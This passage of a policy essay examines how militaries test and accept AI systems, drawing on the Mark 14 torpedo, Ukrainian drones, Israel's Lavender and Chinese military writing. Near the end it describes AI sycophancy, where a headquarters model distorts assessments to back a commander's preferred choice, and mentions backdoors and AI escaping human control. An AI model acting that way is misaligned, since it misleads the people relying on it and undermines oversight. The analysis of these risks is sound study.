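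AI laboratories often rate general-purpose models by their scores on standard puzzles, or by "red-teaming", in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that neither method can show that a model is fit for target acquisition or command, because defense testing starts from the requirements of a particular use. They compare this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. They are right that general tests are not enough to accept a system for use, but such tests can still expose a bad model early and save the cost of a field trial. Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) recommends starting operational tests where mistakes would do little harm and moving gradually to higher stakes.

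Designers can also rely less on the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention that British nuclear guidelines never allowed an operator to assume that safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate backups. A drone might similarly have a simple mechanism that disarms it outside a marked area. The target recognizer would then need much less proof of reliability, though the drone would be useful in fewer places.

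### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the US Navy's standard submarine torpedo when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. It was supposed to run beneath a ship, where a magnetic exploder would set off the warhead and break the keel. The Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes two early live shots that tested the exploder on an experimental torpedo, with the hulk of the submarine L-8 as the target. One torpedo passed underneath and left only a trail of bubbles, and the other sank the hulk. At 90 percent confidence, one success in two tries is compatible with a true reliability from about 3 to 97 percent.

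According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, the U.S. Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target before the war. Torpedoes were scarce, the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for them, had a small budget, and each torpedo cost about $160,000 in today's money. Even so, 22 test shots would have used up only about $3.5 million worth of torpedoes. The method was already known, since Japan had tested its own torpedoes extensively against target ships.

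The lack of evidence concealed a serious reliability problem. The torpedo ran about ten feet too deep, the magnetic exploder misfired, and the contact exploder, meant to work when the torpedo struck a hull, often failed too. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, dates the official announcement of the depth fault to August 1942, the order to disable the magnetic exploder to June 1943, and the repair of the contact exploder to September 1943. Fixing one fault made the next easier to see. In April 1943 the submarine *Tunney* had close shots at three Japanese aircraft carriers, fired from all ten tubes and hit nothing.

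Simple equipment was enough to find the faults once people looked for them. Sailors under Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in Australia and later across the Pacific, fired torpedoes through a fishing net and measured how deep the holes were. In Hawaii in 1943, they dropped torpedoes with dummy warheads from a crane onto steel plate, and seven of ten contact exploders failed when they struck it squarely. If the exploder had been 90 percent reliable, a result that bad would occur about once in 100,000 such tests. Ten drops were therefore enough to show that the exploder was unreliable, although it would have taken many more to show that it was reliable.

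The harder task was getting the Bureau to accept the results. It had first blamed "operator error" by submarine captains, and Defense Media Network recounts that Lockwood had to force it to admit the depth fault. Walker (2022) also credits the eventual repairs to real-world tests of war-production torpedoes by Lockwood's team. A better manual on test design would probably not have shortened the argument much, since the Bureau already believed its torpedoes had passed their tests. The Navy also deployed the torpedo without good evidence that it worked, which counts against the assumption that militaries wait for proof.

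The Bureau trusted the torpedo too much. Captains left port with the magnetic exploder on, as ordered, but rightly switched it off once out of sight of land. According to NavWeaps, distrust of magnetic exploders persisted as late as thirty years after the war. If the later exploders worked, that distrust was unwarranted and had long outlasted the fault that caused it.

### Officers who ignore the machine or obey it blindly

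A decision aid that passes its tests can still give mostly false alarms in use. Suppose, as an invented example, that headquarters software flags reports that suggest an enemy attack. In large, fair trials, it flags 95 percent of the reports that precede an attack and 5 percent of the others. During an exercise in which half of the reports precede an attack, 95 percent of its flags are correct. On an ordinary watch, only one report in a hundred precedes an attack. Out of 1,000 reports, the software then flags about 10 correctly and 50 incorrectly, so only about 16 percent of its flags are correct.

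Although the software has not changed and the trials were honest, an officer who learned to use it in exercises will trust it too much on watch, and one who has sat through months of false alarms may ignore the flag that matters. More trials of the software alone would not help either officer. They need to know how far to trust a flag in their situation, which depends on their training and on how the screen presents the flag. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that an alarm's effect on safety depends on the mix of false and missed alarms, the interface and the operators' training.

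In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to begin with more missiles. He was right to distrust the system, and programs to increase trust in AI can do harm if they raise officers' confidence in false reports as well as true ones. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries misidentified a British jet and an American one as missiles. The crews had little time to check and accepted the classification, and the batteries shot down both aircraft.

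Evaluators can look for these errors by testing officers and software together, with some deliberately wrong advice mixed in, and comparing the results with what each achieves alone. The experts in the CNAS dialogue also wanted tests designed to include human-machine teaming. Accountability is harder to fix. Fear of blame can lead a commander to keep a system switched off, but it can also lead him to defer to it. If he faces punishment for overriding a machine that proves right, but not for following one that proves wrong, he will learn to follow it.

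### When knowledge is the missing piece

Premise 3 is most convincing for a military that has drones, ranges and data but uses them badly. The evaluators who flew 230 sorties in batches of ten got about as much evidence as 42 independent sorties would have given. Spreading the same flights over enough days, places and targets could give them up to five times as much evidence, and they could learn to do this from a book. A military that can spare only 20 drones, or has no pictures of its enemy's vehicles in winter, would gain much less from the same book.

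When a system fails too often, the premise holds only if engineers cannot find the faults, which may not have been true of China's jet engines. The premise is weakest when the problem is trust, because new methods could improve training but would not change who takes the blame. It fails for any organization that treats bad results as somebody else's mistake, as the Bureau of Ordnance did, because better tests would only give it more results to explain away.

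## How much unreliability a military will accept

Premise 4 is that a rival without assurance knowledge would wait rather than field unreliable systems. Whether it waits depends on its acceptance threshold, which is how confident it must be in a system before fielding it. If its current confidence is below the threshold, it holds the system back, and better testing may raise its confidence enough to field it. If its confidence is already above the threshold, it fields the system anyway, and better testing can only rule out some of the systems it would have used.

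### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a state develops 100 drone designs, each with a 60 percent chance of being good, and has a test that is right 90 percent of the time for good and bad designs alike. On average, 54 of the 60 good designs pass, and so do 4 of the 40 bad ones. A design therefore has a 58 percent chance of passing, and a pass raises confidence that it is good from 60 to 93 percent (54 out of 58). A failure lowers that confidence to 14 percent (6 out of 42).

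A cautious state that requires 80 percent confidence would field nothing without the test, because it would have only 60 percent confidence in each design. With the test it would field 58 designs. A bold state that requires only 50 percent confidence would field all 100 designs without the test and 58 with it. The test would improve the bold state's equipment overall, since it removes 36 bad designs and only 6 good ones.

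| Confidence required | Fielded without the test | Fielded with the test | Bad designs fielded, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 14% | 100 | 100 | 40 and 40 |
| 14% to 60% | 100 | 58 | 40 and 4 |
| 60% to 93% | 0 | 58 | 0 and 4 |
| Above 93% | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

The test speeds up fielding only if the state's threshold lies between its current confidence in the design and the confidence a pass would justify. A state that requires 95 percent would need further tests, and one that requires 10 percent would field even the designs that fail.

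Real militaries already do some testing, which changes the comparison. If the cautious state starts with a test that is right 70 percent of the time, a pass raises its confidence in a design to only 78 percent, so it still fields nothing. If the test improves to 90 percent, the state fields 58 designs. The bold state already fields 54 designs with the 70 percent test, 12 of them bad. The better test raises its total to 58 and cuts the bad ones to 4. Help with testing therefore slows a bold state only if its existing tests are too weak to make it reject anything.

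### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose that fielding a good system brings a benefit B and fielding a bad one does harm H, both compared with whatever the military would use instead. If p is the probability that the system is good, fielding it is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or

p > H / (B + H).

When the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80 percent. If a war then quadruples the benefit and leaves the harm unchanged, the threshold falls to 50 percent. The state that was more cautious is now more willing to use the drones, although its engineers have learned nothing new about them.

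Putting values on B and H is a political choice as much as a technical one. Khlaaf and Myers West trace this idea to Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who helped found the analysis of technological risk. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate a risk and society should decide how much of it to bear. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have not agreed on a comparable figure for AI. Apollo Research has proposed that US defense agencies write "acceptable failure rates" on certain safety evaluations into their contracts for AI prototypes, which would at least state part of the threshold in writing. For now, outsiders mostly have to infer the threshold from what militaries do.

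### Cheap drones in a long war

Ukraine's small attack drones show how little reliability a military may accept. A pilot steers a first-person-view (FPV) drone through its camera, and Russian jamming can cut the radio link before the drone hits its target. With "last-mile targeting", the pilot picks an object on the screen while the link works, and machine-vision software steers the drone to it even if the link fails. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* calls this fairly standard on FPVs and compares it to the focus tracking in a decent camera.

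*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and drone manufacturers. It estimates that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from 10 to 20 percent to around 70 to 80 percent, so one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company sells a vision module for about $70, told the Kyiv Independent that early results from one brigade showed a rise from 20 to 80 percent.

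These estimates come from people who make, sell or use the drones, and they disagree about the starting hit rate. A Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024 that hand-flown drones were hitting 30 to 50 percent of the time, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. A rise from 40 to 75 percent would be less than a doubling. CSIS adds that Ukrainian forces expect these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius", which is easier than hitting a chosen point. Kate Bondar, who studies AI in drones at CSIS, suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about it.

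But the army hardly needs the figures to be accurate. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* puts the price of the off-the-shelf drones Ukraine buys at a few hundred dollars each. If a drone costs $400 and hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $2,670. A $70 module then pays for itself if it raises the hit rate to just 18 percent. If the module fails, the drone misses, as most drones did before. A brigade can find out whether the module works by using it in combat.

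Even so, Ukraine flew nearly all its drones by hand in 2024. That year it began to buy 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it built. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Bondar estimated that the military wanted guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, dates large-scale use on FPVs to 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones to 2026. The current share is uncertain because Bondar estimated what the military wanted, not what it received. Cost seems to have slowed the spread at least as much as doubts about reliability, because an expensive processor makes little sense in a drone that flies once.

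Ukraine is much more careful about software that finds its own targets. Euromaidan Press drew on more than a dozen interviews for *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. One developer in Ukraine's National Guard said that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely. Another said that systems that search, identify, decide and attack without supervision were still very hard to make reliable at scale. An officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces, the drone branch of Ukraine's military, said that software trained on footage of Russian tanks still missed many that pilots could see. A German developer claimed that his model identified Russian vehicles with over 80 percent certainty. That figure appears to be the software's own confidence score, which may differ from how often it is right.

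In this case unreliability holds back fielding even during a war, so Premise 4 is partly right. The case gives less support to Premise 3, because the Ukrainians already know that the software misses tanks. They need better pictures and cameras. According to Bondar, most of Ukraine's huge stock of wartime footage came from cheap analog cameras, and the software trained on it can tell a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian.

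### Who gets hurt

How much the risk of hitting the wrong target raises the threshold depends on whose deaths the military counts.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) summarizes a *New York Times* investigation of the strike. 24 Chasa, a Bulgarian newspaper that also covered the investigation, reports that the wreckage held a camera and a small computer but no antenna for contact with an operator. Ukrainian specialists think an operator sent the drone to a general area and its software, perhaps trained to recognize objects such as propane tanks, then chose the target. Ukrainian authorities say Russia had been testing autonomous drones around the city since May.

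The missing antenna is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end. What the software had learned to look for is more of a guess, and all of the evidence comes from Russia's enemy. But if the account is right, Russia was testing an unproven weapon over an inhabited city. A year earlier, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described a new Russian drone, the Tyuvik, whose operator still chose the target.

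Russia is also a useful comparison for China because it lags in some of the same ways. Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the Institute for the Study of War, told Euromaidan Press that Russia was still trying to build an equivalent of Delta, the Ukrainian battle-management system that gives AI a common pool of data to learn from. Russia began experimenting with AI in combat before it had caught up. Such experiments fall short of full fielding, but they expose people to the same failures.

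In Khlaaf and Myers West's account, Starr explained this kind of behavior by observing that autocracies and military organizations judge risk by the welfare of the regime, while democracies also consider the risk to each individual. Harm to enemy civilians may then hardly enter H, but harm to one's own soldiers does. Euromaidan Press found that many Ukrainians and even Russians were wary of autonomous weapons, especially if mistakes could cause friendly fire.

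Ukraine's strikes deep inside Russia are a more complicated case, because a mistake there would also kill the other side's civilians. The Kyiv Independent saw no chance that Ukraine would soon let its long-range drones select their own targets, given how long they spend over Russian cities. Ukraine may count those deaths partly because it depends on foreign support. It may since have loosened this limit. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) relays a government account from June 2026 in which operators fly a drone to a designated area and onboard systems then take over navigation and targeting. "Targeting" could mean choosing among several objects or only homing in on one that a person has already assigned.

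### A human check

A military can also field software it does not fully trust if people check the output. Suppose a program flags 100 people as enemy fighters and is wrong about 10 of them. If an analyst catches 8 of the mistakes and wrongly clears no real fighters, 2 errors remain among 92 names, an error rate of about 2 percent. The rate stays at 10 percent if the analyst approves everything.

The best-known case is Lavender, an Israeli program used in Gaza. Nover's *Israel's lethal AI* summarizes April 2024 reports by the *Guardian* and *+972 Magazine*. The reports cited anonymous Israeli intelligence officials, who said that Lavender had identified 37,000 potential targets with a known error rate of 10 percent. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* notes that *+972* also claimed the military considered that rate tolerable. If the rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700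 people were on it by mistake.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), they told the *Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed fighters they could attack. They say analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. If analysts do that thoroughly, a 10 percent error rate in the database is weak evidence of the error rate of the strikes.

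The dispute is therefore mainly about how good the checks were. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes a source who told *+972* that they would spend 20 seconds on each target and act as a "rubber stamp". At that speed, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At half an hour per name, it would take 18,500 hours, or about nine years of full-time work. A military that adopts AI to produce targets faster has a reason to keep the checks short. The public evidence is anonymous testimony and official denials, so it can't settle how the IDF usually checked targets.

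The error rate also depends on how a target is defined. According to the *+972* report, Lavender loosened the criteria for who counted as a target. Under looser criteria, identifying the same person for the same conduct can count as correct rather than as an error.

A rival can use human checks as a substitute for assurance. A state that doesn't know how to prove its target recognizer reliable can have pilots pick the targets, as Ukraine mostly does, and still gain a lot from guidance software. Human checks work badly when jamming cuts the link to the pilot or events move too fast for anyone to check, which is also when full autonomy is most attractive.

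### Lowering the threshold by order

The United States shows that a government can try to lower the threshold even when it isn't fighting for its survival. Its formal rules for autonomous weapons are strict. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, covers any weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. FAS's *Weapons autonomy* explained at the time that the directive was meant to minimize failures that could lead to unintended attacks. All weapons must undergo testing and management review. Under the 2023 version, senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and deployment unless an exemption applies, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates autonomy in weapons system directive*.

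By contrast, the AI strategy of 9 January 2026 emphasizes speed. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, tells its staff to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". That judgment about B and H lowers the threshold. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials are to weigh risks "as if we were at war". New commercial models should reach users within 30 days of public release, which may be long enough to check a program that drafts supply orders but not to test a target recognizer in every season. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already ordered the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, to cut its staff by about half.

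A critic in Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* complains that the strategy measures success by the speed of adoption and not by reliability or performance. That is only partly fair. The strategy requires monthly reports on deployment speed, but it also requires measures of how much units use each system and how much it helps their missions, and future funding is supposed to depend mainly on those measures of use and benefit. A program that fails constantly would presumably score badly, though only after units had received it.

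NSPM-11, a later presidential memorandum that Donald Trump signed on 5 June 2026, puts more weight on assurance. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* contains separate assessments of it by Vinh Nguyen, a former intelligence official, and Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the 2021 warning about sharing test methods. Nguyen reads the memorandum as demanding AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and describes plans for standard test methods and a dedicated test range. Horowitz finds more continuity than change in it but doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry it out.

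The memorandum also ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, and officials were still revising the directive later that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*.

Evidence about actual projects is thin. On 14 October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use, four said their requirements did not match the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring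 the system after deployment. The unit that helps to teach the tenets had filled three of its ten authorized posts. Ten projects can't represent 300, and some were at an early stage. But the three officials who did not know about monitoring were probably not treating it as a condition for fielding.

A supplier can have a stricter threshold than its customer. Anthropic, an American AI company, had contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon demanded the right to use the model for all lawful purposes. When the company refused to drop the two limits, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors, as Nguyen recounts. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* dates the dispute to February 2026. In October, Anthropic was asking the full federal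 appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The dispute shows that the Pentagon would rather lose a leading supplier than let one limit how its model is used. It is only indirect evidence about reliability, because it was about who controls a deployed system and what the system may lawfully do.

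A Pentagon official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is always "in the loop" for critical operational decisions. That is hard to reconcile with a directive that provides a review process for weapons that attack without further human action. At United Nations talks in September 2026, the American and Russian delegations also pushed to remove a requirement that a human verify targets chosen by AI. The words "predictably" and "reliably" were also dropped from the draft, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays the *Washington Post*. Neither delegation acted as though its government expected to wait for proof of reliability, although a government may oppose a treaty obligation and still insist on reliable weapons at home because it wants to set the standard itself.

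The Pentagon is also blurring the line between testing and fielding. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command as part of a shift toward cheaper weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the program leading up to the command will expand or cut systems based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat. The program's leaders promise not to declare any system ready "on paper". This could be more demanding than a paper review because it requires results from real units, but some of those results will arrive only after the system is in use.

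### Nuclear weapons

At the other extreme, no realistic amount of testing may be enough. Suppose the harm from a mistake by nuclear warning software would be a million times the benefit of good software. By the formula above, the threshold is then about 99.9999 percent. In the worked example, each pass multiplies the odds that a design is good by nine. Seven passes in a row would clear the threshold if the tests were independent, but tests of the same software rarely are.

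In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Better test methods would not speed up the fielding of a system that leaders have ruled out on principle. They could still affect how soon militaries field software that sorts warning data for a human officer, which the agreement does not clearly cover.

### Would a peacetime army behave the same way?

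Ukraine, Russia and Israel all made their choices during wars, and the PLA has not fought a major one since 1979. In peacetime an army loses little by leaving a drone idle, while a drone that strikes a neighbor's ship could end careers or start a crisis. B is small and H is large, so the threshold may well exceed the PLA's confidence in its systems. If so, Premise 4 could be true of China even though Russia's behavior is evidence against it.

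A military at peace also lacks the easiest source of evidence about reliability, which is use in combat. A Ukrainian brigade learns within days whether a guidance module works against Russian jamming, while a Chinese brigade has to rely on exercises and trials. Assurance knowledge, including how to design those tests well, is therefore more valuable to the PLA than it would be to an army in combat.

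But militaries are not always cautious in peacetime. The Pentagon's January strategy told officials to weigh risks as if they were at war, citing competition with other states. The recent US air campaign against Iran was not a fight for survival, so the belief in a race seems to have been a large part of the reason for the order. A Chinese leadership that believed in the same race could give the same order. It could also set different thresholds for different systems, as Ukraine does, and use guidance software and logistics programs while holding back drones that choose their own targets.

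The threshold would probably also fall as a war came closer. In the worked example, a cautious state that has no test and lowers its requirement from 80 to 50 percent on the eve of war would field all 100 designs, including the 40 bad ones. Foreign help with testing would then give it better systems but not more of them.

Even so, once a military decides to field drones, it still needs months or years for factories to build them and crews to practice. An army that stayed cautious until the last moment would enter the war with few AI systems and little experience of using them. If help with assurance had lowered its doubts a few years earlier, the difference would show most in the opening weeks of the war.

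## What Chinese military writers say about untrustworthy AI

The PLA does not publish how much confidence it requires in an AI system before fielding it, but Chinese officers, defense engineers and scholars have written thousands of articles on AI in war, mostly in Chinese and for one another. Four recent studies reviewed large samples of these articles, and all four found writers who worry about what AI might get wrong.

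### Four samples

Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, searched China's main database of academic journals for articles that mentioned AI or machine learning together with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. He read 130 of them in full and focused on the 59 that discuss barriers to military AI. Of these, 20 came from the PLA and its academies, 16 from defense companies and research institutes, and 12 from other universities. Most of the remaining 11 gave no affiliation.

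In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Koichiro Takagi (2025), a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined every article on military theory that PLA Daily printed in 2023. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, written for RAND, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed 16 academic journals along with news reports and officers' public statements. Lim (2026) used the largest sample, counting keywords in more than eight years of PLA Daily for *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*.

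| Study | Period covered | Material | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bresnick | 2020–2022 | 130 journal articles, 59 of them on barriers | Full reading |
| Takagi | 2023 | About 370 newspaper articles, 132 of them on military AI | Reading |
| Wang and colleagues | January 2024 – July 2025 | Over 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries | Reading, sometimes of abstracts only |
| Lim | January 2018 – June 2026 | 145,000 newspaper articles, about 57,000 of them on AI, command or party control | Keyword counts |

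The choice of material explains some of the differences between the findings. Most of the scholars Bresnick cites feared that AI would upset the balance between nuclear powers, for example by encouraging preemptive strikes. Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or about AI escaping human control. Searching for "deterrence" and "strategic stability" turns up people who worry about escalation, whereas the RAND team's journals include *Control Theory and Applications* and *Tactical Missile Technology*, where engineers write about algorithms. Chinese writers may also have lost interest in these dangers. In PLA Daily, Takagi found warnings about both escalation and AI escaping human control.

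The articles Bresnick reviewed also predate the current generation of AI models. The last appeared in December 2022, weeks after the release of ChatGPT. Some of the writers called AI "weak", meaning it could handle only narrow tasks with clear boundaries, and that complaint is now outdated. Complaints about missing test facilities may still hold, since newer models do not remove the need for those facilities.

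### What can go wrong

Bresnick sorted the barriers into seven types: trustworthy AI, data, network and cyber security, sensors, communications technologies, standards, and testing and evaluation. He left out operational concepts and the workforce, which the Chinese writers also raised and which might slow the PLA too.

Under trustworthy AI he gives 20 examples of a concern, and eight are about explainability, which is whether people can work out why a system produced a particular output. One author called it a main bottleneck in the development of AI. Another thought that poorly explained algorithms would be risky in nuclear command or early warning. Four examples concern predictability, three reliability, two controllability, two robustness or security, and one bias. (These are illustrations and not a count of how often each concern came up, so they are only a rough guide to emphasis.)

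One author warned that unreliable AI weapons could make war between great powers more likely. Authors also feared that humans might not fully control AI systems, and they wanted to restrict their deployment. Others pointed out that neural networks trained on too little data perform poorly in new situations and are vulnerable to adversarial samples (inputs designed to cause errors), such as the painted tank in the earlier example.

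Nearly all of these complaints are about AI in general rather than Chinese AI, and Bresnick notes that the US Defense Department has similar doubts. This weakens the case that outside help would speed up the PLA. If nobody can fully explain what a large neural network is doing, no foreign partner can give the PLA a method for explaining it.

The Chinese military writers in the RAND study worried more about data and algorithms, officers who do not understand AI, and the new openings that AI gives an enemy. An enemy could plant a backdoor in the software or feed it fake signals, maps and videos. Even without enemy interference, the software might create an "information cocoon" by showing a commander only one kind of evidence until he overlooks the rest. It might also make errors that no human would make, so its users would not look for them.

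A newer worry is sycophancy, in which AI models tell people what they want to hear. Liu, in *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*, reports on an article that PLA Daily printed on 9 June 2026. Its author traced the problem to training methods and human feedback. If people give higher ratings to answers they already agree with, a model can learn to agree with them. The author warned that a model in a headquarters might ignore alternatives and distort its assessments to support a choice the commander had already made. The author called this a "severe threat" that could lead to miscalculation, losses and collateral damage.

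Sycophancy is hard to test for because the error depends on who asks and how. Suppose decision-support software correctly predicts an attack from the south when a staff officer asks a neutral question, but wrongly confirms an attack from the north when a general asks it to. This software would get full marks in a trial made up of neutral questions.

Engineers have similar complaints about the tools they use themselves. Sözcü's *Savaşları bir anda tersine çevirecek hata tespit edildi*, a Turkish news report, describes a warning about language models that Zhang Xianzhe, an engineer linked to the institute behind the J-20 fighter, published in a Chinese defense journal on 20 June 2026. Zhang wrote that the models invent convincing radar frequencies, weapon ranges and enemy bases, and that these can end up in aircraft designs and simulations. He proposed restricting models to reliable military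 data, giving them searchable reference databases, writing more precise instructions, and having different AI systems check one another's answers. Developers in other countries use the same remedies, so Chinese engineers seem to know what to try, at least for this problem.

The obstacles to military AI look largest in command. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, found that PLA researchers see AI-enabled command and control as the next major development, though a distant one. They name political risk, bias, unreliability, and a shortage of trustworthy data and skilled people as obstacles. This list does not show that unreliability is the obstacle holding the PLA back.

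### Standards and testing

Bresnick's findings on standards and testing bear most directly on assurance. He concluded from the articles that the lack of robust standards and testing resources was among the most serious threats to the systems China wants for future wars. He also thought these problems might be especially relevant to the PLA, unlike the general doubts about trustworthy AI. The ranking is his own judgment, since he did not publish a count of how many authors put testing first.

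The complaints about standards are mostly about making equipment work together. Some authors described development under "scattered and chaotic conditions" and wanted common designs, interchangeable parts and shared data formats. In their view, intelligent weapons were still at an early stage of standardization, and engineers were building unmanned boats and submarines without robust standards. A drone may be perfectly reliable but unable to send its images to a ship because the two use different formats, and a foreign safety standard would not fix that.

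The writers' concerns about testing are closer to the warning about assurance knowledge. They argued that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation a war might produce. They also complained that trials are expensive and can be dangerous, that China lacked standards for running them, and that evaluators had no good way to measure how "intelligent" a system is. Some added that people will not trust a system if evaluators cannot verify its abilities.

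They also proposed solutions, including standard data sets for testing AI-guided missiles, dedicated sites for unmanned equipment, better simulation methods, and test standards for drone swarms and human-machine teams. Several wanted manufacturers to test each component separately and then test the whole system. Testing the whole system can catch problems that separate tests miss, such as drones that fly well alone but collide in a swarm.

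These proposals, which Chinese authors had published by 2022, closely resemble the practices that the experts in the CNAS dialogue later agreed on. At least some of the PLA's researchers were therefore familiar with the basic principles of good testing, though running a test program that follows those principles is much harder than publishing them.

More recent sources offer less evidence on testing. Wang and colleagues do not include it among the three main areas of weakness they identify, although they cite PLA researchers who built a framework for rating the vulnerability of the army's AI systems. Lim found warnings in PLA Daily that a model trained on narrow data may score well in an evaluation and then perform poorly.

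*Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026) reports that Xi told the Politburo in late July 2026 to expand the military use of unmanned intelligent technologies. In the same speech, he called for "rigorous combat-oriented test and evaluation". He was speaking about combat capabilities in general, so the remark is weak evidence that he is concerned about AI in particular. As reported, he asked for more AI and more testing together, without telling the PLA to finish one before starting the other.

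### The commander's last word

The standard position in PLA Daily is that machines may sort sensor data and draft options, but a human commander makes the final decision and bears responsibility for it. Lim counted 45 articles that explicitly stated this position in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

Much of the increase reflects the newspaper's growing coverage of AI. Articles that mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, while the share of them stating the commander's authority rose from 4.7 percent to 6.1 percent. Even this rise mostly reflects a change of subject, because articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, and the statement became only slightly more common among them. Lim's figures show that an official position persisted during the enthusiasm for AI, rather than that distrust grew sharply.

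The usual justification for keeping the commander's role has little to do with reliability either. Writers in PLA Daily argue that no algorithm can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Proving that a planning program was flawless would not answer this objection, because the program still could not face a court-martial. Officers may also have another motive. Lim points out that defending the commander's role protects the standing of the officer corps against threats from software or politicians.

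Other military writers put less weight on human control. Takagi found a forecast in PLA Daily that AI would first improve commanders' decisions, then plan whole operations, and finally dominate decisions on the battlefield. In August 2026, Sizov described an article in which the head of the Army Engineering University called for automating decisions in real time. Scholars from the same university and another PLA institution wrote in the same journal about using algorithms to help commanders make plans, which is closer to the official line.

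Xi may also compare the software with his officers. If the alternative is a general he suspects of disloyalty, he may accept software that makes more mistakes. In January 2026 the defense ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, two of the PLA's most senior and experienced generals. Lim suggests that Xi is now betting on AI to make up for commanders he has removed or does not trust, and Nouwens thinks the leadership could turn to AI to get around disloyal officers.

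### What censored writing can prove

Bresnick warns that authors outside the PLA may lack access to sensitive AI work, and that those inside it may not be free to discuss what they know. Censors can remove whole publications, and authors can leave things out to avoid trouble. Bresnick therefore makes no claim about how much influence these authors have or whether their perceptions are correct.

PLA Daily has a different limitation. It belongs to the Central Military Commission, the body through which the party commands the armed forces, and prints nothing without authorization. Lim therefore treats a position the newspaper repeats for years as evidence of what the institution is willing to endorse, not of what officers privately believe. He is equally careful about what the newspaper omits. It never connects officers' false reports to the data that military AI learns from, which could mean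 that nobody has noticed the problem or that nobody is allowed to write about it.

Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness. For example, he took a call for China to develop better test standards as evidence that the existing ones were inadequate. This is reasonable, but it can overstate the problem. An engineer who calls for a new test site may believe that China has none or that the present one is too small, or he may want funding for his own institute to build it. The inference matters most for testing, where Bresnick found more discussion of how to build good practices than of flaws in current ones.

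Lim's keyword method has the opposite weakness. It can cover 145,000 articles, but it can't distinguish an author who has thought about command from one who merely adds the approved sentence. Lim says his numbers show how often the newspaper frames an issue in a certain way and don't replace a close reading.

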